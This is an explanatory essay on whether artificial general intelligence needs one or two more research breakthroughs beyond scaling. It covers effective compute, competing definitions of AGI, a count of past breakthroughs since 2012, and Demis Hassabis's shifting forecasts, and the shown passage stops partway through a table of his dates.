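# Whether AGI needs one or two more research breakthroughs, and the forecast of a GPT-6 around 2027

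## AGI, scale and how timelines are stated

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive work. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and several other companies are trying to build it, and forecasters try to predict when one of them will succeed. Much of the disagreement is about whether larger models, more computing power and steady refinement of current methods will be enough. The alternative is that AGI also needs a discovery on the level of the transformer, the neural network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and that most large language models still use. If current methods are enough, the date of AGI depends mostly on money, chips and electricity, which people can project with some success. If a discovery is needed, the date also depends on when somebody makes it.

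### How developers build a present model

A language model is a neural network, in effect a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers feed the network text, computer code and often images, have it predict what comes next, and adjust the parameters to reduce the prediction error. To scale this stage, they enlarge the network, the data and the amount of calculation together. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), describes approximate power laws, which means that multiplying the inputs by a fixed factor cuts the error by a roughly fixed proportion. Developers also need to balance the size of the network with the amount of data. Chinchilla, a DeepMind model from 2022, did better than larger models trained on too little data. On current estimates, developers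 will run out of good human text later this decade.

After pretraining, a network can continue a text fluently but does not reliably do what a user wants. Developers therefore fine-tune it on examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, such as a mathematics problem with a known solution or a program that must pass a set of tests, and the training software adjusts the parameters towards the attempts that scored well. Scaling up reinforcement learning takes more tasks, more attempts at each, and longer attempts. It needs less human text than pretraining because the model produces the attempts itself. However, it also needs a way to score them, which is easy in mathematics but hard for something like a business plan.

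These later stages used to be a small addition to pretraining. Genewein and colleagues report that over the past year these stages have started to match and overtake pretraining in compute. The meaning of "scaling" has therefore shifted, and two people who argue over whether scaling has slowed may be talking about different stages.

Developers freeze a model's parameters when training ends, so every user gets the same network and conversations don't change it. The amount of calculation behind each answer can still vary. The model can write out a long chain of intermediate steps first, which companies market as "thinking", or it can produce many candidate answers from which a program picks one. Researchers call this test-time scaling. There is some tradeoff between it and model size, since each step takes more calculation in a larger network, and model sizes may grow more slowly for that reason.

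Developers also connect models to tools such as search engines, document stores, code interpreters and simulators. A model that uses an interpreter for a long multiplication gets an exact result, whereas its own prediction might be slightly off. Tool use has no standard unit of scale. In practice, developers scale it by letting a model take more actions in a row or by running more copies of it at once.

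### Compute and effective compute

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model, measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, at about 2e25 FLOP, a 2 followed by 25 zeros. A chip that can perform 1e15 operations a second and uses 40% of that capacity for useful work performs about 3.5e21 useful operations in a hundred days. A training run the size of GPT-4's would therefore need about 5,800 such chips for a hundred days.

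Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that reduces the computation needed for a given result. Effective compute is the actual compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress since a base year. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year hardware performance per dollar grows about 1.5 times, spending about 2.5 times, and algorithmic efficiency about 3 times.

A company that uses 1 unit of compute in the base year and follows these trends will use 1.5 × 1.5 × 2.5 × 2.5, or about 14, units two years later. Its methods will be 3 × 3 = 9 times as efficient. Its effective compute will therefore be about 127 units, which means it can train a model that would have taken that much compute with the base-year methods.

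The three factors multiply to 11.25 for a single year, which Genewein and colleagues round down to 10. The algorithmic factor is much less certain than the hardware factor. They cite another measurement that puts it at about 6 instead of 3, a difference that compounds to a factor of 32 over five years. Some efficiency gains also probably hold only for certain abilities or model sizes, so multiplying them over many years would overstate the total.

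A more basic limit is that the measure only covers results that earlier methods had already reached. Researchers estimate algorithmic progress at a fixed level of performance, for example by working out how much less computation it now takes to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. An ability that no earlier model had at any practical amount of computation has no baseline, so the measure can't capture a discovery that produced it. Genewein and colleagues attribute most of the measured gain to the accumulation of many small changes, and little of it to rare breakthroughs like the transformer. So it is reasonable to count ordinary algorithmic progress as part of "the same".

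A forecast of effective compute is also not enough to predict ability, which may grow at a different rate. If each further step in ability takes ten times the compute of the step before, exponential growth in compute brings only linear improvement. If ability grows in proportion to compute, it grows exponentially too. Genewein and colleagues consider either outcome, or anything in between, possible.

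### What counts as AGI

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is based on paid work, so a system could qualify even if it were very bad at unpaid tasks and at a minority of paid jobs. A program that needs a person to direct every step would not qualify, however good its output, because it is not autonomous. OpenAI has since put less emphasis on the term. Sam Altman, its chief executive, published new principles in 2026 that are more concerned with the present and with questions of power, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

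Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of DeepMind, defines AGI more strictly, as a system that can exhibit all the cognitive abilities humans can. He told a panel in February 2026 that his definition had never changed, The News International reported in *New AGI benchmark*. He also proposed an "Einstein test" for it, which The Asia Business Daily described in *DeepMind CEO*. Developers would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and then see whether it could derive general relativity on its own, as Einstein did in 1915. Hassabis said a system that could do this would be AGI.

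Almost no human would pass this test, because its standard is the best the human brain has achieved, which is far above what a typical person does at work. The test would also be hard to run. Current models have all been trained on text about general relativity, so someone would have to train a new one only on text from before 1911, and far less of that survives than developers now use for pretraining. A failure might then show only that there is too little old text for current methods. Hassabis could fairly answer that there was enough for Einstein, and that needing so much more data is itself a sign that something is missing.

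Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder and its chief AGI scientist, distinguishes three stages. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* describes "minimal AGI" as an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. "Full AGI" covers the whole range of human cognition, including exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories and symphonies, which is close to Hassabis's definition. Artificial superintelligence comes after that. Legg proposes a two-step test for minimal AGI. The system must first pass a broad suite of typical human tasks. Teams of people with full access to every detail of the system then search for weak points for months, and the system passes only if they find none.

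| Definition | Whose performance sets the bar | Tasks that count | Permitted gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | People who do the work | Most economically valuable work | Unpaid tasks and a minority of paid ones |
| Legg's minimal AGI | A typical person | Cognitive tasks that most people can do | Exceptional achievements |
| Hassabis's AGI | The best people, Einstein included | All human cognitive abilities | None |

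The last column probably matters most for dates. Present models are far better than people at some tasks and worse at others, so a definition that averages over tasks will be met earlier than one that depends on the weakest ability. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) divides cognition into ten faculties and sets one of the stricter standards, under which a system that falls short in any one faculty does not match human generality. According to the paper, how much each faculty matters for practical work is still an open empirical question.

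Suppose that in 2029 a company has a model that does most paid work better than the people now doing it, for days at a time and without supervision. Its parameters are frozen, so although it keeps notes, it cannot get steadily better at an unfamiliar job over several months, the way an ordinary new employee does. This model is AGI under OpenAI's charter. It does not meet Legg's minimal definition, because most people can learn lastingly from experience, and a team looking for weak points would quickly find that the model cannot. It has also produced no new physics, so it fails Hassabis's test. Three forecasters could agree on all of this, and also agree that lasting learning will arrive in 2033 and original theories on Einstein's level in 2038, yet give 2029, 2033 and 2038 as the date of AGI because they define it differently.

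Legg himself gives two dates for this reason, with full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, suggested that people might later date the arrival of AGI to this model, while Legg called it premature to declare AGI achieved, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. Business Standard assessed the model against the two parts of the charter's definition, breadth and autonomy, and saw the clearer advance in autonomy. Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, but 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of automating workflows with many steps. These scores do not establish that it outperforms people at most paid work.

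Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 is harder to interpret. The benchmark places a model in small game-like worlds without instructions, and human testers solve essentially all of them. Astra scored 99.9% in a set-up that let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next, and 62.7% in the standard set-up, which removes that reasoning after every move. So people who share a definition of AGI can still disagree about whether Astra meets it, depending on whether they count this memory as part of the system. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, said that even the higher score does not prove AGI, because the games are closed and rule-bound, unlike the real world.

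### A timeline is a probability distribution

A person's "timeline" to AGI is their forecast of when it will arrive. A careful forecast spreads probability over many dates rather than naming a single one, and leaves some for the possibility that AGI never comes. The figures below are invented and describe an imaginary forecaster at the end of 2026.

| Year | Chance that AGI arrives in that year | Chance that it has arrived by the end of that year |
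|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 4% | 4% |
| 2028 | 10% | 14% |
| 2029 | 12% | 26% |
| 2030 | 9% | 35% |
| 2031 | 7% | 42% |
| 2032 | 6% | 48% |
| 2033 | 5% | 53% |
| 2034 to 2040 | 17% | 70% |
| Later or never | 30% | |

In this forecast, the most likely single year for AGI to arrive (the mode) is 2029. The median is 2033, the year when the chance that AGI has already arrived passes 50%. A newspaper could truthfully report either year as the forecast, but readers who saw only 2029 might not realise that the forecaster gives AGI only a 12% chance of arriving that year. The forecast has no average date because it includes some chance that AGI never arrives.

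AGI timelines are usually stated as medians, such as Legg's 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028. OpenAI's charter also uses a median, though less explicitly. The company promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that comes close to AGI first, and gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. That condition amounts to a median no more than two years away, and whether anyone has met it depends on the definition of AGI.

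Like most real forecasts, the imaginary one has a long right tail, because AGI cannot arrive before today but could be late by any amount. Even if compute is all AGI needs, nobody knows how much. If it needs between a thousand and a billion times today's effective compute, and effective compute grows tenfold a year, AGI is three to nine years away. If spending on chips levelled off, improvements in hardware and algorithms alone would multiply effective compute by about 4.5 a year, and the range would become roughly five to fourteen years. Genewein and colleagues warn that with uncertainty of this kind a median may not be much use for making decisions, so it seems wise to ask also for the chance of an early arrival and of a very late one.

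If AGI needs a discovery that nobody has made yet, the late tail of the forecast becomes even longer. Forecasters can use the measured growth rate of compute to calculate how long it will take to reach a given level. To estimate the wait for a discovery, they must first decide what kind would count, then look at how often discoveries of that kind have been made.

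## What counts as a breakthrough, and how often one comes

In December 2025 Demis Hassabis guessed that AGI would need "one or two more big breakthroughs" in addition to scaling. Axios' *Transformative AI is coming, and so are the risks* quotes him as specifying a "Transformer level or AlphaGo level" advance. AlphaGo is the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. Hassabis distinguished advances of this size from the innovation that goes on all the time, including in scaling existing techniques. Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, quotes him as saying a month later that scaling up "also involves innovation". So a great deal of new research could happen before AGI that Hassabis would not call a breakthrough. His two examples show roughly how big a breakthrough must be, but they don't provide a rule for judging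 other cases.

### A working definition

One workable definition of a breakthrough is a new idea that gives an ability, or a rate of improvement, that more compute with older methods would not have given in practice. Ordinary algorithmic progress only achieves existing results with less compute. Engineering makes larger training runs possible, for example by keeping thousands of chips busy or by stopping the numbers inside a network from growing out of control. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, argue that recent research on model design was valuable mainly in the same way, because it made larger amounts of compute usable. Scaling has always depended on such work, so "scale is enough" should not be taken to mean that companies can simply buy more chips.

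The words "in practice" matter because, under the power laws of pretraining, an older design can in principle reach almost any level of prediction error above some floor if someone pays for enough compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Steven Byrnes, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, as writing that leading companies frequently find improvements worth about 1.2 times their compute, sometimes 2 times, and every once in a while 10 times. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the training compute of the largest models grows about fivefold a year. At that rate, a company that missed a tenfold improvement would make up for it in about 17 months. Even a large one-off saving is therefore weak evidence of a breakthrough. The evidence is much stronger if the saving grows with scale, or if the older method would have needed more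 compute than anyone could buy.

A sudden jump in ability doesn't always need a new idea either. Steve Newman (2025) notes in *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* that small improvements can add up until a model crosses a threshold nobody had noticed. That would look like a breakthrough from outside, but it would support the scale-only view.

### Six hard cases

**Deep networks on GPUs (2012).** Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained AlexNet on more than a million labelled photographs, using two graphics processors (GPUs) made for video games. It won the ImageNet image-recognition contest with an error rate of about 15%, against 26% for the runner-up. AlexNet was a convolutional network, a type more than twenty years old. Its novelty was that it worked at a large size, thanks to better training techniques, a big dataset and cheap parallel compute.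 The rival programs relied mostly on hand-designed image features, so faster chips would probably not have closed the gap. Computer vision researchers recognised the result as a breakthrough almost at once, although few people outside the field noticed.

**AlphaGo (2016).** DeepMind combined neural networks, which proposed moves and estimated who was winning, with Monte Carlo tree search, a method of searching through possible continuations. Earlier search programs had reached only the level of strong amateurs, and Go has far too many possible games for brute force. DeepMind used a lot of compute for training and during play, but it needed the networks to direct the search. The public and experts both saw a breakthrough, since many had expected it to take another decade for a program to beat a top player. The case is difficult because AlphaGo could only play Go.

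**The transformer (2017).** The transformer is the clearest breakthrough of the six, and the one people were most likely to underrate in the year it appeared. Google's researchers presented it mainly as a way to translate text better and with less compute, and its importance became clear only later, as compute grew. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers alongside LSTMs, the recurrent networks most language researchers had used before. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. By extrapolation, they put the factor at about 77 for the training runs of 2017 and several hundred for those of 2023, so anyone who kept scaling LSTMs would have fallen further behind every year.

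**Very large pretraining (2020).** OpenAI's GPT-3 had nearly the same design as GPT-2 but over a hundred times as many parameters, 175 billion in all. It could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, which smaller models did poorly. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) attributes about 93% of the improvement in text prediction between an early transformer and GPT-3 to more parameters and data. By the definition above, GPT-3 was therefore scaling and not a breakthrough. At the time, some researchers took it as proof that scale would keep working, while others saw a bigger text predictor. One can still argue for including it, because before 2020 few people would bet millions of dollars that a bigger model would do qualitatively new things.

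**Training on human feedback (2022).** People compare a model's answers, and developers use the comparisons to train it to give answers people prefer. OpenAI's testers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the full GPT-3. Researchers had published the method in 2017 for video games and simulated robots, but it wasn't much use for language until there were strong pretrained models. Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, suggests that it would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2. ChatGPT made the method famous in November 2022, but several prominent researchers, including Yann LeCun, saw little new in the underlying techniques. It is a borderline breakthrough, since it mostly made existing abilities easier to use.

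**Reasoning learned by reinforcement learning (2024).** OpenAI trained o1 to write out long chains of intermediate steps and reinforced those that led to correct answers. In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimate that an ordinary model would have needed roughly ten times as much pretraining to do as well on science and mathematics tests, with a plausible range from 1 to 100 times. The reasoning training probably added less than 20% to training compute. About half of the gain came from this training and half from longer thinking. That multiplier alone would be weak grounds for calling it a breakthrough, but progress also sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that on three of four measures, reasoning models brought a one-off jump, followed by improvement two to three times as fast as before.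 Those three measures are concentrated in mathematics and programming, where software can check answers, and the fourth showed no acceleration.

Compute mattered both before and after o1. Beren Millidge points out in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that reinforcement learning began to work partly because pretrained models had become good enough to succeed at some of their attempts, which gave the training something to reinforce. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* estimates that OpenAI then increased the compute for reasoning training about tenfold from o1 to o3. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, so a year and a half of progress came entirely from training after pretraining. Within months of o1's release, Newman was calling this kind of training the one major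 breakthrough since GPT-4.

### Two counts and their weaknesses

A strict list of breakthroughs should include only advances that scaling could not have replaced and that helped with many kinds of task, while a loose list can include all six.

| Advance | Older idea behind it | Strict list | Loose list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep networks on GPUs, 2012 | Convolutional networks, about 1989 | Yes | Yes |
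| AlphaGo, 2016 | Monte Carlo tree search, 2006 | No, too narrow | Yes |
| Transformer, 2017 | Attention in translation networks, 2014 | Yes | Yes |
| Very large pretraining, 2020 | GPT, 2018 | No, mostly scaling | Yes |
| Human feedback, 2022 | Same method on games and robots, 2017 | No, borderline | Yes |
| Reasoning, 2024 | Policy-gradient reinforcement learning, 1992 | Yes | Yes |
| **Rate over 14 years** | | **3, or 0.21 a year** | **6, or 0.43 a year** |

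The strict rate is about one breakthrough every five years, and the loose rate is about one every two and a half. Newman's "every few years" fits either. Leaving AlphaGo off the strict list is somewhat awkward, because it is one of the two breakthroughs Hassabis uses as his standard. Adding it brings the strict list to four breakthroughs, or 0.29 a year (about one every three and a half years).

People list breakthroughs in hindsight, so they leave out promising ideas that led nowhere, and what they include depends on where they think the field was heading. Jack Morris, in Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI*, counts four breakthroughs: deep networks, transformers, human feedback and reasoning. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, lists almost the same four since 2010. Neither includes AlphaGo, because both writers were tracing how language models developed.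 If the first AGI relies heavily on tree search, later lists will probably have AlphaGo near the top.

Starting in 2012 also raises the rate, because the period begins with a breakthrough. Without it, the counts fall to two and five, or 0.14 and 0.36 a year. Starting much earlier lowers the rate further, because Alexander names only two landmarks before 2010, neural networks in the 1950s and the multi-layer perceptron in 1967, which leaves a gap of 43 years. On the other hand, the counts may miss recent breakthroughs, which would make the rate too low. A list written in 2018 might well have left out the transformer, and an idea from 2025 or 2026 could be just as easy to overlook now.

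It is also unclear which date to count for a breakthrough. In Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms*, Alex Wissner-Gross looked at six well-known AI advances between 1994 and 2015 and found that the key algorithm was on average about 18 years old, while the key dataset was less than three. The chess computer Deep Blue, for instance, used a 14-year-old planning algorithm and a six-year-old collection of grandmaster games. Morris similarly argues that each of his four breakthroughs let developers learn from a new source of data: labelled images, the web, human judgements, and programs that check answers. Both writers chose their examples in hindsight, and almost any success has some old algorithm behind it. Still, if they are even partly right, the missing idea for AGI may already be in print. The wait would then depend on how long someone takes to make it work at scale, and the rate at which people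 publish new ideas would be a poor guide to that.

Even without these problems, the samples would be tiny. If breakthroughs arrive at random around a steady average rate, three in 14 years is compatible, at the 95% level, with a true rate anywhere from 0.04 to 0.63 a year, or from one every 23 years to one every 19 months. Six in 14 years is compatible with a rate from 0.16 to 0.93 a year. These ranges overlap so much that the choice between the lists matters less than it seems to. The past rate also may not hold in the future.

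### How much progress came from a few large steps

Several groups have measured pretraining efficiency directly instead of counting events. Ho and colleagues fitted a statistical model to about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved roughly every eight months, which extrapolates to a gain of about 22,000 times over nine years. They estimated that the transformer contributed a gain of 7.2 times, with a range of 3.3 to 46. Because such gains multiply, researchers calculate shares on a logarithmic scale, where a tenfold gain is half of a hundredfold one. On that scale, the transformer's share is about 20%, or nearly two years of ordinary progress. This would mean that most of the gain came from other, mainly smaller improvements, as the DeepMind report by Genewein and colleagues also says.

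Gundlach and colleagues reached a very different result by experiment. They took a small modern transformer, replaced its components one at a time with older versions, and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most replacements raised it by less than a factor of two. The individual gains over an LSTM multiply to 21.7-fold, but the measured total was 7.9-fold. The researchers then compared LSTMs and transformers at several sizes and extrapolated to the compute of 2023. The table shows how they divide the total gain of about 3,360-fold.

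| Source of the gain | Gain at 2023 compute | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Chinchilla's better balance of model size and data | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Everything else they included | 2.6 times | 12% |

The two studies differ mainly because Ho and colleagues treated the transformer as a fixed multiplier. Byrnes explains the problem with an imaginary case in which developers switch to transformers in 2018 and then change only the amount of compute until 2025. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows tenfold as the models get bigger, a study that compares models by year will record a tenfold gain in algorithms over those seven years, even though the algorithms did not change.

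Anson Ho, who led the earlier study, now finds it plausible that much of the measured progress came from scaling up a handful of innovations. He also points out that Gundlach's LSTM runs all used less than 1e17 FLOP, while the conclusions extend to 1e23. A small error in the slope would make a large difference over that range. Henry Josephson (2025) reviewed the same period in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* and reached a similar conclusion. He credits perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain to advances that help only at scale, nearly all of them the transformer and its derivatives. The 99% is a judgement based on published results and tests of one fairly small model.

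Patel and Han trained small models with the published designs and datasets of successive years from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, while better designs made it only 3.7 times more efficient. Their comparison begins with GPT-2, so it excludes the switch to transformers. Most of the data gain came from wider collection and more careful filtering of web text. Gradual work therefore seems to have contributed a good deal after 2019, though less through new algorithms than the term "algorithmic progress" suggests.

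I think the evidence suggests that progress in model design has come more from a few large steps than from many small ones, though the exact shares are quite uncertain. A forecaster who extends the trend in algorithmic efficiency may therefore largely be extending the returns on an idea from 2017, which depend on compute continuing to grow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives a reason for caution about this.

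According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), if compute stopped growing, researchers might shift to developing algorithms that make better use of small training runs. Past large advances may have depended on scale partly because compute was growing and researchers looked for methods that could use it.

Byrnes counts human feedback and long reasoning among the changes that efficiency figures do not really measure, so two of the six cases above are almost entirely missing from these totals.

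### How much of the dispute is about words

Epoch AI has published two different descriptions of reasoning models. Ho and Berg called them a major algorithmic innovation, plausibly larger than the transformer on some tests. *The promise of reasoning models* describes them as continuous with earlier innovations and focuses on how companies divide their compute between developing models and serving users. Both descriptions are reasonable, because OpenAI needed a new training method to build o1 and then got much of the later improvement by spending more on that method.

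Two forecasters can expect the same events in the same years and still disagree in a survey about whether AGI needs another breakthrough. Both might expect a method for lasting learning in 2029, about as novel as o1 was, and AGI in 2032. If one of them considers both reasoning models and the 2029 method to be kinds of scaling, she will say that scale is enough. If the other considers them both breakthroughs, he will say that AGI needs one more.

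A better question is what they would expect if developers kept today's training methods and added only compute, data and engineering. If one expects AGI by 2033 and the other expects progress to level off, they really do disagree. Hassabis describes the remaining disagreement similarly. He is sure that large foundation models will be a key component of AGI, and asks whether they will be the only one.

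In _AGI, ASI, A*I_ (January 2026), the mathematician and consultant John D. Cook argues from history against assuming that nothing is missing. He notes that some researchers already felt around the release of GPT-4 that AI needed something more, and that reasoning models and tool use have arrived since. He asks where the field would be if everyone had said three years earlier that it needed nothing else. Evidence from early 2025 supports him. Morris observed then that two very large new models, Grok 3 and GPT-4.5, were only marginally better than their predecessors, while reasoning models were improving quickly.

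But the missing advances came soon. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and o1 just 18 months later, in September 2024. Someone who believed in 2023 that nothing more was needed would have been wrong about the ingredients, but could still have forecast the date well, since researchers kept looking for new methods regardless. Cook's example also concerns the models of 2026, and it cannot show that AGI needs another idea. However, reasoning was a favourable case. The basic learning method was decades old, pretrained models had just become good enough to use it, and software could mark the answers in mathematics and programming. A missing ability without those advantages could take much longer.

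## The view that one or two more breakthroughs are needed

Demis Hassabis is the best-known defender of the view that AGI needs scale and a little more. He co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and led it until a change of role announced in August 2026. He is now chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet, and chairs DeepMind's board, according to Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026). He has explained his view in interviews, a piece at a time. Put in order, it has five premises:

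1. Present systems lack certain abilities, such as lasting learning after release.
2. AGI requires those abilities.
3. Scaling and ordinary refinement will probably not supply them.
4. The gap is small, so one or two new ideas will close it.
5. Large foundation models, meaning networks like Gemini or GPT that developers train on very broad data, will remain part of the final system.

The first three are enough to conclude that AGI needs a breakthrough. A person could accept all three and still expect AGI in 2060. Hassabis is more optimistic because he also thinks the gap is small and the field can build on existing models.

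### What present systems lack, and whether AGI needs it

Hassabis's list varies slightly between interviews. In April 2026 he named continual learning, better memory, long-term planning and consistency. Kantrowitz reports that at Davos in January he had also included control of a physical body and the ability to invent a scientific theory or a genre of art. His usual example of inconsistency, given in a DeepMind podcast transcribed by Versolexis, is that models win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad but make trivial mistakes on logic problems posed in a certain way.

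He gave nearly the same list in January 2025: reasoning, hierarchical planning, long-term memory, consistency and the invention of new hypotheses. So fifteen months of fast progress removed very little from it. The models may still have improved a lot on each item without any item leaving the list.

Most chatbots keep the same parameters after release, but people dispute whether this leaves them unable to learn. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast, the host Sonya Huang objected that assistants already store memories about their users and pick things up from the conversation. She also mentioned a code-completion model from the software company Cursor, whose parameters do change as people use it. Javed accepted the example but said that Cursor has to pool data from very many users before each update. A single user can't teach the model something particular that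 way.

Hassabis is not certain that every item is missing. He told the start-up investor Y Combinator in April that present systems could not invent a game as good as Go from a short description of what makes a good game, but that if a creative enough person managed it with today's tools, the only thing missing had been the right way to use them (Y Combinator's *Demis Hassabis* has the transcript). Some of the evidence is also out of date, because GPT-6 Astra, released months later, did much better on the ARC-AGI-3 games when the surrounding software let it keep its reasoning between moves. At least in small game worlds, software around the model can make up for a lot of missing memory.

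Whether AGI requires these abilities depends on the definition. Hassabis's definition covers every human cognitive ability, so it includes them automatically. Sam Altman told Kantrowitz in late 2025 that he wished people could agree that AGI had already "whooshed by". Hassabis replied that AGI should not become a marketing term. OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of paid work, and under that definition good notes might adequately substitute for lasting learning. A person can therefore reject the premise that AGI requires these abilities without disagreeing with Hassabis about any fact, and forecasters who use a looser definition shouldn't assume that his claim that something is missing applies to it.

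### Whether scaling could supply the missing abilities

Hassabis has become less sure that AGI needs another breakthrough. In December 2025 he told Axios he suspected that one or two would turn out to be necessary. At Davos a month later he called it an open question whether scaling would be enough, and placed himself among the doubters only "if you were to push me". By April 2026 he put the chance that big ideas were missing at about 50-50, both to Y Combinator and on the podcast 20VC, which Versolexis transcribed. He therefore considered it about as likely that existing techniques, with incremental improvements, would be enough. Citing him as a firm believer that AGI needs a breakthrough is somewhat misleading.

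One of his reasons for doubt is that the returns on scaling have fallen a bit. He said on 20VC that each new generation of language models used to bring an enormous jump in performance, perhaps almost a doubling. The gains are still substantial, but they are getting harder to get from the same ideas.

A second reason applies only to memory. A larger pretraining run produces a better network, but developers still freeze it afterwards. They can enlarge the context window, the amount of material a model can take in at once, which is measured in small units called tokens. Hassabis told Y Combinator that a million tokens hold only about 20 minutes of live video. At that rate, an assistant that watched its user's life for 16 hours a day would collect about 1.4 billion tokens in a month. Even if all of this fitted in the context window, the system would have to search it for whatever mattered to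 each decision, which also takes compute. Hassabis would prefer a method that stores only the important things, as the brain does.

This argument shows that scaling is an expensive way to provide memory, not that it cannot work. If the cost stays too high, a cheaper method would count as a breakthrough under the definition used here, but costs have fallen quickly before. Dario Amodei of Anthropic is the most prominent person to reject the premise altogether.

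DeepMind is pursuing both scaling and new ideas, and Hassabis said at Davos that it could do so "with maximum force". In practice, the two compete for the same chips. On 20VC, he named compute as the biggest bottleneck, partly because researchers have to test a new idea at a reasonable size, or the result may not hold in the main system. He also told Y Combinator that nobody has enough spare compute to build two different frontier models at maximum size. Dividing the effort makes sense for someone who gives even odds on whether new ideas are needed. But it is weak evidence about those odds, because a company as rich as Google would probably fund new ideas even if it thought they were unlikely to succeed.

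### Why one or two, and not five

Hassabis told Y Combinator that big ideas might be left to find, but "I don't think it's more than one or two." He did not explain the number. In the same month, he said on 20VC that "quite a few things" were missing. Both statements can be true only if one idea can supply several of the missing abilities, or if ordinary progress will supply most of them.

It is reasonable to think that the missing abilities share causes. Hassabis, who wrote his doctoral thesis on memory, points out that the brain replays important episodes during sleep and works them into what it already knows. An artificial version of this process might provide both continual learning and better memory, and reduce the need for huge context windows. He also thinks that long-term planning in the real world depends on a world model, a system's internal picture of how things behave, so progress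 on one should help the other. If so, two ideas would provide most of the missing abilities. Reasoning models are a precedent, since a single training method improved their mathematics, science and programming.

The number of breakthroughs needed also depends on how large an idea must be to count as one. By Hassabis's high standard there have been only three or four since 2012, so AGI might need only one or two more even if it is many years away. But a count that leaves out smaller advances is less useful for forecasting, because five medium-sized problems could easily take longer to solve than one large one.

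Some items don't fit into either group. Nobody knows whether a model that learned on the job would stop making elementary mistakes or begin to propose new theories. Robotics is another candidate for a breakthrough. According to the website Stellar Moments' summary of a January 2026 Bloomberg interview, Hassabis expected a "breakthrough moment in physical intelligence" in 18 months to two years, and said that the algorithms still needed to become more robust with less data. If he meant "breakthrough" in his usual sense, this would be one of the two.

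Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, has a much lower opinion of language models than Hassabis, yet he also sees about two missing pieces: networks that keep learning, and a way for them to form their own abstractions, the higher-level concepts people use to plan. However, his 2022 research plan divides this work into 12 steps, and people usually count more parts in a problem when they have to solve it than when they look at it from a distance.

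The need for one breakthrough can also go unnoticed until another is made. When models couldn't do a job for an hour, it mattered little that they couldn't improve at it over several months. Once they can learn from experience, some other weakness may turn out to be the obstacle.

A simple calculation shows what would have to be true for AGI to need only one or two more breakthroughs. It takes five abilities from Hassabis's list (continual learning, memory, long-term planning, consistency and invention) and assumes that each has the same chance of needing its own breakthrough, independently of the others.

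| Chance for each ability | No breakthrough needed | One or two | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 50% | 48% | 2% |
| 30% | 17% | 67% | 16% |
| 50% | 3% | 47% | 50% |

The top row gives even odds that nothing big is missing and very little chance that more than two breakthroughs are needed, which is close to what Hassabis said in April. His numbers are therefore coherent, but they imply that ordinary progress will probably deal with any given item on the list. Someone who gives each item a 50% chance of needing a breakthrough should expect two or three, and more would not be surprising. These counts would be lower if some items share a cause, and higher if one item involves several separate problems. Hassabis has seen unpublished research that could justify his optimism, but outsiders cannot check it, and the public argument for a limit of two is weak.

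Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, rejects the idea that the gap is small. In *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, Marcus (2026) accepts Hassabis's definition of AGI and his Davos account of what present systems cannot do, and concludes that AGI will not come this decade and is not even close. The claim about this decade is consistent with what Hassabis said at Davos, but the list of missing abilities can't establish that AGI is not even close. Hassabis used the same list to support a forecast of five to ten years. Getting from the list to a date requires an estimate of how fast researchers solve such problems, and neither man gives much of one.

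### How Hassabis's dates have moved

| Statement | Forecast | Years implied | On missing breakthroughs |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 5 to 10 years | 2030 to 2035 | One or two, at a guess |
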